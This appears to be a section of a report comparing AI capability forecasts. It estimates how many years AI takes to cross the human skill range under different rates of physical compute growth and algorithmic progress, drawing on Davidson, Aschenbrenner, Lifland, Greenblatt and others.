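Davidson's evidence about single domains includes the Go estimate of 1 to 3 OOMs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph argues that such evidence doesn't belong in an estimate of the effective FLOP gap. The gap runs from the economically useful task that is easiest for AI to the hardest one. AI had already crossed the whole human range in many domains before entering it in others, so the range within one domain is weak evidence of the distance between domains.

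Estimating the gap from a single domain can make it look too large, because differences in human skill also reflect practice and motivation, and only the very best Go players can make a living from the game. A single domain also leaves out how much harder some other kinds of work are for AI, which can make the gap look too small. Schneider-Joseph suggests picturing all intellectual work as a landscape in which area is market value and height is difficulty for AI, measured in orders of magnitude of compute. The gap is the difference in height between the highest and lowest points.

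As a made-up example, suppose matching a weak human at translation takes 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP and matching the best human takes 10²⁸, while the figures for running a company are 10²⁹ and 10³¹. Each skill is 2 OOMs wide and takes 1.8 years to cross at the reference rate of effective compute growth, 1.13 OOMs a year. But AI needs 5 OOMs and 4.4 years to get from the bottom of the first skill to the top of the second. Neither skill's width can be worked out from the 5 OOMs alone.

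Davidson partly agrees, writing that single domains, especially Go, understate the gap, and he treats them as a low-end estimate. Schneider-Joseph replies that a forecaster with several lower bounds should use the largest, whereas Davidson seems to average them with his other estimates. Schneider-Joseph seems right, which means the gap may well be larger than 4 OOMs, though this doesn't change the width of a single skill.

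### Higher algorithmic rates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave algorithms a much larger role in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each add about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. At the combined rate of about 1 OOM a year, the reference width of 2 OOMs takes about 2 years to cross, or about 4 years if only physical compute is counted.

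He gets the algorithmic rate by extending two trends that Epoch AI researchers had measured, one for image classifiers and one for language models. His account of OpenAI's models fits an equal split between physical compute and algorithms less well. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, physical compute grew by 3.5 to 4 OOMs and algorithmic efficiency by 1 to 2, so algorithms supplied between a fifth and just over a third of the growth. Over those four years, algorithmic efficiency grew by 0.25 to 0.5 OOM a year, and his chosen rate is at the top of that range.

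Aschenbrenner also cites the cost of running a model that solves half of the problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems, which fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years. He acknowledges that a model that is cheaper to run may not be cheaper to train. Competition between companies and better chips also lower prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The study found algorithmic progress of a factor of about 3 a year, which is close to Aschenbrenner's rate and far below what the raw prices suggest.

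His 0.5 OOM leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", which covers learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and tool use. Some of these gains count as algorithmic progress, so his total for effective compute is probably too low if crossing the human skill range depends on them.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, made a higher estimate in May 2025. He put software progress at about 6.3 times a year and physical compute growth at 4.5 times a year, so software accounts for 55% of the growth in OOMs. At these rates, the reference crossing takes 1.4 years.

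Most of the measurements Lifland started from showed that the compute needed for a given result on text prediction and general knowledge tests fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year. For mathematics and programming, the factor was above 10. Comparing successive models from Alibaba's Qwen family at equal compute gave about 4. He settled on 4 overall, then raised the logarithmic rate by a third because some innovations, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. This gave a factor of 4^(4/3), or about 6.3, a year.

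He was highly uncertain about this last step, which shortens the reference crossing from 1.6 to 1.4 years. The measurements he started from may already include part of the effect, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to innovations of this kind. The adjustment also depends on training runs continuing to grow.

### From effective compute to human ability

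In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt connects effective compute more directly to differences between people. He estimates that each tenfold increase moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. (Someone one standard deviation above the median is better than about 84% of them.) The same increase also allows three times as many copies of the AI to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

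Most of the evidence comes from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, though the gap ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus, and Greenblatt estimates that it had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were also about one standard deviation apart in programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute. If o3 also used better methods, effective compute increased by more than 1 OOM, and each OOM adds less ability than these figures suggest. Comparisons with brain size and AlphaGo Zero suggest two or more standard deviations per OOM, but Greenblatt gives them less weight.

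These figures give a crossing time. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, and the top quarter begins at about 0.7. The distance between these two points is 3.6 OOMs. Greenblatt puts overall progress at a factor of about 15 a year, or 1.2 OOMs, so the crossing takes 3.0 years. At the reference rate of physical growth alone, it would take 5.5 years.

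Greenblatt also considers a rule based on rank, in which each OOM improves an AI's position in the profession by a factor of 20. Going from 500,000th to first then takes 4.4 OOMs, which is 3.7 years if algorithmic progress is included and 6.7 years if it isn't. He suspects that the rank rule is more accurate near the top of the human range and that the other rule is more accurate beyond it. He calls the exercise speculative. Both widths would be smaller if developers used all of the extra compute to improve the AI's ability instead of using some to run more and faster copies.

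### The forecasts on one scale

The next table applies each forecaster's rates to the reference width of 2 OOMs. The row for Cotra uses her early rates. Greenblatt gives only a total growth rate, so his row assumes physical compute growth of 4.5 times a year. The last row uses the Epoch AI figures from Astral Codex Ten's review of Bio Anchors.

| Forecaster | Physical growth a year | Algorithmic progress a year | Effective compute | Physical compute only |
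|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.75 times | 1.3 times | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |
| Davidson | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 4.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Greenblatt | 4.5 times | 3.3 times | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Lifland | 4.5 times | 6.3 times | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI's figures | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |

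Algorithmic progress shortens the time to cross the human skill range by a third at Cotra's rates and by more than half at Lifland's. Estimates of physical growth also differ enough to move the physical-only figure from 8.2 years to 3.1. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's full model in 2025, found that using the rates in the last row moved its forecast for AI that can do all cognitive tasks to 2030, compared with Davidson's own median of 2043.

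The later forecasters agree on growth of at least 3 times a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aschenbrenner and Lifland both rely on the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and Greenblatt states his total without deriving it. If that study overestimates algorithmic progress, as Whitfill suspects, some of these forecasts are too fast.

### The case for a physical-only bound

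Given this uncertainty, there is a good argument for also reporting the physical-only figure of 3.1 years. If the width assumes a fixed algorithm and physical compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the crossing can take longer than 3.1 years only if developers' methods get worse. The figure also requires no assumption about how much progress in language models carries over to the skill, which is an advantage when the skill has little training data or few researchers working on it.

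Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. In an article for Epoch AI, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past innovations and ran small experiments. They found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances. Slower hardware growth could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well.

The 3.1-year bound leaves some room for such a slowdown. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, physical compute growth could fall to a factor of 1.5 before the crossing took longer than 3.1 years, because effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5. If half of the algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, physical growth could fall only to a factor of about 2. Lifland expected it to fall to 1.55 by 2031, which is barely above the first limit and below the second, so the bound might not hold for a crossing in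 the 2030s. Recalculating the bound with growth of 1.55 would give 10.5 years, which is safe but too long to be of much use.

The physical-only figure is a poor best estimate. Cotra lowered her algorithmic rate partly because she doubted that gains on narrow tests would carry over, and progress was much faster than she expected. Whether 3.1 years is cautious depends on who is using it. A forecaster who uses it avoids claiming that AI will improve faster than the evidence shows. But a government or company that has to prepare before AI reaches the level of the best humans risks underestimating how fast AI will improve, so Lifland's 1.4 years is more cautious for its planning.
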